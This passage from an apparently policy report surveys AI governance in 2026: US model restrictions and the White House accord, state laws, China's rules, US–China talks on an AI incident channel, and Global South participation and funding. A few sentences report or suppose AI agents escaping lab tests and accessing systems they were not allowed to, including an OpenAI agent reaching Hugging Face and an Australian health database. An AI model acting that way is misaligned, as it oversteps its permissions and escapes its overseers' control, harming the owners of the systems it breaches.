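But the Commerce Department didn't need the order to act. In June it used the wide powers Congress has given it over exports to take a product off the market. A developer that skips the early tests today breaks no rule in the order, but it knows the government can act against its model after release, so talking to officials first is safer. Lawfare therefore seems right about the effect for the most capable models, even though the order's disclaimer is legally accurate.

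Two cases in one month are a small sample. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government acted more out of anger at Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, than out of fear of its models. If so, the June ban was more a punishment than a policy. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government was not just singling out Anthropic. Those restrictions do make a general policy more likely, but they don't rule out anger at Anthropic as the motive for the June ban.

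Transformer also calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects to how this one did it. A normal licensing system would tell a company which standard it has to meet and how to appeal, whereas the threshold here depends on classified tests. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information.

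The secrecy also causes problems abroad. A foreign regulator can't accept American tests as satisfying its own rules unless it knows what the tests involve, and China can't be confident that the United States holds American companies to a standard that nobody outside the government and the companies has seen.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

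The promise to hire auditors goes further than the Seoul commitments, under which each company judges its own safeguards. The six companies include Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which signed it.

Companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards, which is awkward because an auditor can only check a company against some standard. If the January text requires, say, that a model under test can't reach the internet, an auditor can look for a connection, but if it requires "appropriate" containment, the auditor will mostly be reviewing the company's own judgment of what is appropriate. The company also pays the auditor and can replace one that is too strict, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

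No regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord. Still, companies will probably take a promise to a government that has just forced a competitor's product off the market more seriously than the same promise to the OECD.

### State laws

Most binding rules written specifically for American frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

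California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a large company could pay under the AI Act, so its law depends much more on publicity. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar aims but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

These laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. The administration wants one national policy, which would spare companies from following 50 sets of rules. But if Congress removed the state requirements without replacing them, frontier developers would be left with an unpublished federal framework and their own promises.

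### China's rules for public AI services

China regulates AI through separate rules for particular technologies rather than a single law like the AI Act. A company launching a chatbot there deals mainly with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which is true of almost any popular chatbot, the company must carry out a security assessment and register before launch.

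Official technical guidance from February 2024 defines a passing result. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and testers draw a sample of at least 1,000. The chatbot must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything sensitive, including ordinary questions about Chinese history.

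The 31 risks include ethnic discrimination, leaks of personal information and unreliable medical advice. They also include content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A single procedure thus serves both consumer protection and censorship, and a company can't choose to comply with only one. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

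Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. The company that generates a video must add a label that viewers can see and another in the file's metadata. A platform that hosts the video then checks the metadata:

- If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If there is no such metadata but the person who uploaded it declares that AI made it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
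- If there is neither, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected.

China's rule is binding, unlike the G7 code's provision on watermarks, and it places duties on platforms as well as developers. A determined forger can still strip the metadata, and the platform may not notice.

China's internet regulator published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August, a much faster process than the EU's. Chinese ministries can issue such rules without a vote in the legislature, and they could quickly drop provisions that companies found unworkable. For instance, the draft would have required a chatbot's output to be true and accurate, while the final text requires companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

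China's generative AI rules don't cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore leave internal testing largely uncovered, as do the research exemptions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty. A Chinese government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of human control over AI, but it is voluntary.

| | United States, federal | China |
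|---|---|---|
| What the process covers | Models with advanced ability to carry out cyberattacks | Public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Main concern | National security | Content, social stability and consumer protection |
| Are the criteria public? | No | Mostly |
| Legal force | Voluntary, with export controls in reserve | Binding |
| Before public release | Developers can offer early access | Developers must pass an assessment and register |

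The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that the American approach could come to resemble China's. It argues that the Chinese government can veto both which AI products people use and what those products may say. It says a White House that vets models before release could likewise demand concessions unrelated to safety, because companies would need its approval before they could earn revenue from a model. The warning is reasonable and is a strong argument for publishing the criteria. It is a weaker argument against testing itself, because a rule limited to hacking or biological weapons gives officials little excuse to ask about a chatbot's politics.

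### Why Washington opposes global rules

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticises international efforts, including those at the UN, the OECD and the G7. It says they favour burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That September Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

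The complaint about Chinese influence has some merit in technical standards bodies, where companies send engineers to write the texts. But it can't explain opposition to the G7's work, in which China has no part. The complaint about burdens is also hard to reconcile with the G7's code and the OECD Principles, which require almost nothing that a company could call a burden. The administration may be more worried about later texts than about these.

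At home, the White House has written that overseeing AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding. The events of June make it hard to read this as a general objection to oversight. The administration evidently accepts that governments sometimes need to restrict a model, but it objects to anyone else deciding when to do so.

### Two offers to the rest of the world

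The United States mainly offers other countries American technology. A July 2025 executive order created a programme for groups of companies to sell complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from government lenders. The Action Plan presents this as a way to keep allies from depending on rivals.

China offers technology too, but presents it as part of a plan for governing AI. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for developing countries to have a larger voice, for discussions at the UN about an international AI body, and for testing based on a system's level of risk. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies that hold back other countries, an obvious reference to American export controls. China's action plan of July 2025 turned these themes into 13 points, including shared infrastructure,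 open-source models, common standards and training for people in the Global South.

The same month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China gave it the broad tasks of helping countries innovate together, narrowing gaps in access, and coordinating countries' approaches to governance. None of these tasks would let it inspect laboratories or fine companies. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. These appear to be the countries that helped China found the organisation.

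With China, that makes 29 countries, or about 15% of the UN's membership. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to Beijing Review's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), which means many governments attended without joining. The organisation is too new to have much of a record. Its value to members will depend on how much computing power and money China contributes, and on whether other members can outvote it.

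The chair's statement indicates China's priorities. It calls for "giving prominence" to capacity-building and criticizes an "unfair distribution of power" in AI. Its opening points concern innovation, the use of AI across industries, open source and data. It mentions security and regulation, but contains nothing as specific as the ministers' warning in Seoul about models that deceive people or copy themselves.

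A West African government might want an AI adviser for farmers who speak a local language. An American package would probably give it a stronger model and the chips to run it, but the supplier would usually keep the weights, so the ministry might not be able to change the model much. China can offer an open-weight model that local engineers could download and adapt, and can train those engineers. The ministry would still need somewhere to run the model, and China has few advanced chips to spare. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably "many years behind", though as an American official he has an interest in that view.

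The June ban made American models less attractive to foreign customers by showing that Washington could cut off their access to a leading model overnight. Nobody can take back open weights once a ministry has downloaded them, though this permanence is also their main danger. RANE warns that restrictions on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese companies sell theirs abroad.

Both countries mainly offer inclusion in the benefits of AI. A country that buys an American package gets no say in American rules. China also promises its partners a voice in governance, but they have no vote on the domestic rules that Chinese developers follow.

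### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Talks resumed under Trump in 2026. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met in September, alongside trade negotiations. Roytburg points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that these talks took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

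Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the two governments issued almost identical statements on AI, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House also reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's statement still used "AI". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has described.

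Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what Americans have described as results of that meeting has much weaker support than the September text:

| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments' written statements, September |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written statements, September |
| AI should always remain under human control | China's written account of Shenzhen, as Xi's words |
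| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared remarks before Shenzhen, as something he expected |
| A human role in major military actions | Bessent's television interview after Shenzhen |

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to AI not being autonomous in "major military actions". The difference matters for a ship's defences, which may have only seconds to shoot down a missile. A rule about "any" decision would require a person to approve each shot, but a rule about "major" actions might not.

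The word "involved" is vague too. An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in five minutes is involved, but has an average of 1.5 seconds for each. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Voice of America found no mention of the understanding in the written statements after the talks.

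China's account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. China's 2023 initiative already included the phrase about human control, so Xi could repeat it without conceding anything. Bessent may still have described a real agreement, since leaders often reach oral understandings. But Chinese officers have no public text to follow, and a later American president could reasonably ask exactly what Xi had accepted.

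The two countries continued to compete throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

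### What the two could do quickly

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Suppose an agent escapes from an American laboratory during a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. The bank's engineers can see that the attack came from the United States, but not whether a spy agency ordered it. The US government could use the channel to quickly explain what happened and share technical details that help the bank remove the agent, which could prevent further damage and retaliation. An OpenAI agent did much the same to Hugging Face last summer.

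EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments haven't said who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be, or what the other side should do after an alert. Washington also can't warn Beijing about an incident that the company hasn't reported to Washington. California's law requires companies to report to the state, and allows up to 15 days in most cases. China's general rules on serious cybersecurity incidents give most network operators four hours, but they weren't written for escaped AI agents. A common reporting deadline for companies would therefore improve the channel more than a better telephone line would.

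A government may also hesitate to admit a failure to its main rival. Exchanging alerts is closer to a Stag Hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each side mainly needs assurance that the other will be honest. The two governments could make honesty less risky by promising not to impose sanctions over an alert, at least where the company reported quickly and nobody intended harm.

They could also compare methods for testing models before release. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected this to be part of the dialogue. The two sides could do this without sharing their models, for example by giving the same harmless practice task to their own evaluators and checking whether both reach similar scores. This would help each side understand the other's results, but it wouldn't prove that they are true. Some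 details would have to stay secret, because a good test for hacking ability also shows what a hacker needs.

A limit on training frontier models would be far harder, because neither country can currently see what the other's laboratories are doing. Even the US government relies on American labs' voluntary disclosures for much of what it knows about them. Chesterman observes that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to get used to talking before an AI crisis happens.

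Two governments can move fast. Four months passed between the agreement in Beijing to talk and the announcement of the incident channel, and neither legislature had to ratify anything. Either leader could abandon the arrangement just as quickly. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Durability would matter most after a change of president or a falling-out between the current two.

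### Whom a two-country deal would leave out

If the escaped agent broke into a hospital in Brazil instead of a bank in China, the September statements would not oblige either government to warn the hospital. The EU could use its powers over companies that sell there to learn something about the attack. Most other countries have no such powers and would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass the warning on. A simple fix would be to extend the channel so that whichever government sends or receives an alert also notifies any country where the agent has been active.

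Other countries would also have no say over what the two chose to discuss. Washington and Beijing both want to avoid an accidental conflict, but they have less reason to talk about whether an AI recruitment tool discriminates or how a poor country can afford computing power. Neither is likely to raise the other's use of AI for surveillance if that would endanger a security deal. Their rivalry already affects outsiders who weren't consulted. A data centre in Southeast Asia that rents American chips to Chinese customers may lose business because of the November rules, whatever its own government thinks of them.

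A deal between a few powers can later include other countries. In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to finish a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, then opened it to every other state. More than 100 eventually joined. But earlier negotiations had failed for years, and France and China refused to sign. The three powers could also detect most forbidden tests from a distance, which made cheating risky, whereas nobody can yet detect a dangerous AI training run that way.

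## Which countries take part and which benefit

Most governments had no part in the first international agreements on AI. The usual measure comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General. Of the UN's 193 members, seven belonged to all seven AI initiatives in the report's sample, and 118 belonged to none.

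### How the UN arrived at 118

The sample consisted of the OECD Principles, the G20 principles, a 2022 declaration by GPAI's ministers, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty. A country counted if its own government had endorsed the text or, for the treaty, had joined the drafting. Belonging to the EU or the African Union wasn't enough. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one in Europe.

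This pattern partly reflects which initiatives were counted. Only G7 members could endorse a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have scored seven out of seven. All 46 members of the Council of Europe could join its treaty talks, so Andorra counts as included while Bangladesh doesn't. The G20 took its principles from the OECD's, but the two count as separate initiatives. The sample leaves out regional agreements and UN texts such as UNESCO's recommendation, which every UNESCO member had adopted.

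The count also isn't weighted by population. The 118 countries that belonged to no initiative make up 61% of the UN's members but a much smaller share of the world's people, because China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil each belonged to at least one.

The New Delhi Declaration has since reduced the number. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it by 21 February 2026, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days. Two of the resulting 91 are organisations, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, which leaves 89 countries. (This probably explains why published totals differ.)

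Only 75 countries belonged to any of the original seven initiatives, which left out 118 UN members. The New Delhi declaration was endorsed by 89 countries, so at least 14 of them were outside the original 75. If all 89 are UN members, adding the declaration to the sample cuts the number of excluded countries to 104 or fewer. Adding the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to every member, would cut it to zero.

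According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, over 100 countries have "no meaningful voice" in AI governance. That may well still be true, because a government can endorse a finished declaration without having influenced it.

### Six countries compared

| | France | South Korea | Brazil | India | Kenya | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
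| Adheres to the OECD Principles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Belongs to GPAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Had a vote on the G7 code | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Endorsed the Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Endorsed the New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as host | Unclear | Yes, after the summit |
| Belongs to the network of AI safety institutes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
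| Took part in the Council of Europe's treaty talks | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Has a vote in the UN General Assembly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is unclear whether Kenya endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, because The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) names only about half of the endorsers, and Kenya isn't among those named.

South Korea is rich, has a large AI industry and hosted a summit, but it had no vote on the G7's code and took no part in the treaty talks. Kenya belongs to fewer groups than Brazil or India, but it is the only one of the three that takes part in the network's model testing. Bangladesh left the group of excluded countries by accepting a text that other governments had already agreed.

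A table of members can leave out countries that take part by invitation. Tanner and colleagues report that France brought Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea into summit discussions on AI in 2026, the year it chaired the G7. Guests can argue for changes to a text, but the host can withdraw their invitation the following year.

### Drafting, delegations and experts

The countries that write a text decide what it covers, and a government that joins later can't easily add a subject. The UN advisory body listed subjects that mattered to excluded regions but rarely appeared on the agendas of the main initiatives, including access to computing power, the governance of training data and the use of AI in war.

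Late arrivals also pay more to comply. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that standards contain their writers' assumptions, while everyone else bears the cost of adapting. For example, a standard for checking recruitment tools might list the ethnic groups that matter in the United States. A Kenyan software company would have to run those checks to sell its tool abroad, then design different ones for Kenya.

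Governments may also miss important decisions that look procedural. Schoemaker warns that the scope of the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact may be settled before the UN's next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January. The scope affects what the UN will do about AI for years, but a ministry with one official for all digital policy may have nobody following the decision.

Travel is a more obvious barrier. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, campaigners, investors and academics, reports that Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the Geneva dialogue, acknowledged criticism that the meeting couldn't accommodate every member state and pointed to efforts to pay for delegates who couldn't afford the trip. Holding meetings in different countries can help too. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Barbados was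 to host the UN scientific panel's second in-person meeting in November.

A delegation also needs people who understand the technology. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad, often to companies that pay far more than a ministry or university at home. They recommend training officials, funding policy research at local universities, and giving regional working groups real power to decide. Some of this has started. The Global Center on AI Governance opened in South Africa in 2024, and AI Safety Asia trains civil servants.

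Civil-society groups from excluded countries have sometimes been present when their governments weren't. Okolo and Raji list Bangladesh, Fiji and Nepal among the countries with experts or campaigners at a 2018 conference where such groups endorsed a set of guidelines for AI. But these groups can only try to persuade. Before the Geneva dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance called for an approach to AI led by the Global South (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). The co-chairs left out the bans that campaigners had proposed.

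The excluded governments don't all want the same thing either. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix collected some of the positions:

- **Türkiye** called for a UN convention on AI.
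- **Barbados** wanted rules that every state has had a chance to shape.
- **India** defended each country's right to develop its own models and strategy.
- **Nigeria** refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia".
- **Argentina** promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.

Giving one or two developing countries a seat, even large ones, is a poor substitute for wider participation, because no single representative of the Global South could have spoken for both Türkiye and Argentina.

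### Regional agreements in the Global South

Governments outside the main forums have written their own texts on AI governance. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted an AI summit in Kigali, where 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI. Only six African countries belonged to any of the seven initiatives in the UN's count, but support for the declaration suggests that the low figure isn't due to a lack of interest.

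The African Union's AI strategy, which its executive council endorsed in July 2024, aims to build skills, infrastructure and local industry as well as manage risks. According to Okolo and Raji, it covers four kinds of risk: harm to the environment, AI failures such as bias, wider social effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. The strategy would treat a data centre draining a town's water supply as an environmental risk, but under the EU's AI Act, the water used to run a chatbot wouldn't raise the chatbot's risk level.

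Asia has no continent-wide text. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN published a guide in February 2024 with seven principles similar to the OECD's, although most ASEAN members don't adhere to the OECD text. Under the guide, a low-risk system can act with little supervision, but a person must stay in control of a high-risk one. The guide also includes case studies and a risk assessment template, which make it more practical for companies than the African strategy.

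Latin American and Caribbean governments produced the Santiago Declaration at a meeting in Chile in October 2023. It adopts all ten of UNESCO's principles on AI ethics, so these governments based their regional text on one they had been able to vote on. A working group led by Chile has proposed a permanent council to bring national policies closer together. Several Caribbean states, including Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, and Trinidad and Tobago, also help lead a Commonwealth consortium on AI, which offers training and support for new companies.

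Okolo and Raji found no dedicated AI framework in force in the Pacific island states. Fiji planned to have one by 2027, and Papua New Guinea was drafting its own. Most Pacific island states are remote and have small administrations, and many are still working on basic internet connections.

*Governance Gaps* (2025), a study by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, counts 734 AI policies and similar documents worldwide up to 2024, of which only 24 are laws or binding agreements. The Global South, defined to include China, produced 20% of the new documents in 2017 (about 10) and 38% in 2024 (about 29). Excluding China, Peru was the only developing country with a comprehensive AI law by January 2025, and that law was more about economic development than safety.

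According to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), 59% of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84%.

### Computing power, use and languages

Computing power is the most unequally distributed of the benefits. The UN advisory body reported that, as of September 2024, none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. Either the body did not count China as a developing country, or it missed China's clusters altogether. For the rest of the Global South, the figure is consistent with Stanford's later count of state-backed AI supercomputers.

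A country can benefit from AI without a giant computing cluster, because adapting or running a model takes much less computing power than training one. The UN's financing report sets the minimum at some local computing power and data storage, reliable electricity and internet access, usable data, and people who can adapt an existing model.

Internet access limits how many people can use online AI tools. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures showing that 27% of people were online in low-income countries, 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide. Nearly three-quarters of people in low-income countries therefore couldn't use an online chatbot directly, however cheap it was. Actual use must be lower than these figures, since not everyone online uses AI.

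People who do get online may find that AI works less well in their language. In the safety institutes' third joint test, automatic graders did badly in Kiswahili, so a company that sells a chatbot in Kenya may miss failures it would have caught in English. The UN's financing report attributes part of the problem to a shortage of well-kept data in smaller languages, which local institutions could collect if they had the money.

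Poorer countries have more suppliers to choose from than before. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, points to growing offers from India and the Gulf states as well as China. Competition should lower prices and may get a ministry better terms, but it won't give the ministry engineers to run what it buys.

### Promised money and spent money

The UN advisory body estimated that a fund to give every country a minimum of AI capacity would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including gifts of computing time and other help from companies. That was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. The main promises and funds compare as follows:

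| Promise or fund | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund, as António Guterres proposed it in February 2026 | $3 billion | Still a proposal in September 2026 |
| Africa AI Fund, from the Kigali summit | $60 billion | Proposed |
| New Delhi summit's charter on wider access to AI | None stated | Voluntary framework |
| Infrastructure investment announced in New Delhi | More than $250 billion | Promises, largely commercial |
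| World Bank's Digital Development Partnership | $10.7 billion | Invested in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022, but in digital projects generally |
| Digital stream of the UN's Joint SDG Fund | $250,000 | Granted to one project, with 2.27% delivered by the end of 2023 |

Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports Guterres's speech at the New Delhi summit. If $3 billion is the fund's total, it would cover three to nine years at the annual amount the advisory body estimated. Infrastructure promises announced at the same summit were more than 80 times as large.

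Governments have moved slowly on the fund. In 2024 they asked the Secretary-General for a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity, and he published it in July 2025. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the promise, lists submitting that report as a completed milestone, but the milestone does not show whether any country has received money. In September 2026 the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still calling for support for the proposed fund.

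Only the last two rows of the table record money already in use, and neither is good evidence of spending on AI. The World Bank partnership pays for broadband, digital public services and the like, which AI depends on but countries would want anyway. The UN project had delivered about $5,700, or 2.27% of $250,000.

The $250 billion can't fill the gap, because investors expect a return. The UN's financing report divides countries into five tiers by how developed their AI sectors are, and concludes that returns in the bottom two tiers are often too low to attract enough private money. Those countries would have to rely on taxes, aid or charity. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, therefore asks for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). Publishing what each donor has promised and paid would be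 a cheap way to start.

### Does a safety agreement need every country?

The UN advisory body argues that AI rules must cover the whole world to prevent a race to the bottom, and that any outright ban could be enforced only with global support and monitoring. The development think tank ODI (2023) adds that governments left out of the process may not accept the resulting standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, also calls for a framework centred on the UN.

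One argument for a smaller agreement is that a limit on frontier models doesn't need Bangladesh's signature, because Bangladesh can't build such models. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, which few companies can afford. On this view, an agreement needs to bind only the countries where those companies are based, and waiting for 193 governments would delay the rules without making anyone safer.

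The reply is persuasive for training, but more countries would have to take part than it first seems. An American company could train its next model in a data centre in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, so either those countries would have to join or the US government would have to regulate the company's work abroad. The group might grow to a few dozen countries, still far from all of them.

AI incidents are harder to limit to a small group of countries. On 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia isn't home to any of the leading AI developers, but its officials were in a position to find out what the agent had reached. A similar incident could happen in any country with computers on the internet, so each one needs people who can recognise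 such an attack and know whom to tell.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the case for binding only the countries that host frontier developers. These models are cheap to run. At four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes of memory and fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, or roughly one server full of data-centre chips, which a university or a well-funded criminal group could afford.

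The UN advisory body points out that training a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, even while the cost of the most advanced models rises. If that cost halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $31 million in five years, and companies in dozens of countries could then build one. An agreement among today's host countries would delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

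The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to fix vulnerable software in hospitals and power stations. But after someone publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous ability, a person could misuse them from almost any country, and the police there would have to make the arrest. Every government would need laws against the misuse and officials able to investigate it. Even so, it makes sense to bind the countries that host the developers first, because a rule that applies before publication has to reach only a few developers.

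Such a rule would also harm countries outside the agreement. The UN's financing report recommends open and shared models for poorer countries because adapting a model is much cheaper than building or licensing one. If the hosts stopped their developers from publishing weights, a hospital in Nairobi might lose the only advanced model it could afford to adapt, and Kenya would have had no say in the decision. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, raised a similar concern at the UN Security Council, saying that slowing frontier AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The hosts could partly address this problem by offering supervised access to the models they restrict, at a price public hospitals could afford.

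## What the agreements have changed in national law and company conduct

Many governments have written AI rules since 2019, and most leading developers now publish safety policies, but international agreements may not have caused either change. Governments may have been responding to scandals at home, and companies may have wanted to reassure their customers.

The best evidence that an agreement influenced a national law is a distinctive detail that drafters would be unlikely to choose independently, such as the OECD's wording about a system that "infers" how to generate outputs. A general duty to be fair or transparent is weak evidence, since almost any drafter would include one. An agreement affected a company if it led the company to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. Nobody can observe that directly, but it helps to know whether the company acted just before a deadline and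 whether similar companies that had promised nothing did the same.

### Rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on national law. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including Brazil, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It excludes the United States and China to focus on places that have to govern models built elsewhere.

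The researchers looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded how binding each provision was and whom it addressed, and noted when a full search found nothing. They used an AI model to propose most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. By 30 July 2026 they had 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills.

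The provisions cover similar subjects almost everywhere. Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, and only South Africa has none. Schwab and colleagues think governments drew on the same few international texts. They trace the idea of regulating models by their abilities to the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process.

The legal force of these provisions varies much more. Only 85 of the 382, or 22%, are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own, though two, France and Germany, apply EU law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding rule in force that requires model developers to report serious incidents.

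Governments also disagree about which models to cover. Seventeen of the 20 define general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI. Fifteen of those rely on a description of the technology or of what it produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a threshold based on a measurement of the model itself, the amount of computation used to train it. A developer can calculate whether its model passes that threshold, but may need legal advice on whether the model fits a description.

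Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 ban or restrict a use of AI, 24 an ability and 13 a harmful result. A regulator can test a model for a forbidden ability before release, but can't enforce a ban on a use until somebody has misused the model. Despite the ministers' warning in Seoul about chemical and biological weapons, the study found only one prohibition that deals with such weapons, and none on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ordinary weapons and hacking laws may cover some of this, and the study left out defence and national security.

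The summits may have had more influence on institutions. Eleven of the jurisdictions now have an AI safety institute or a similar body, and nine of the ten members of the institutes' network are in the sample. But only one of these bodies, the EU's AI Office, has the power to act on its test results.

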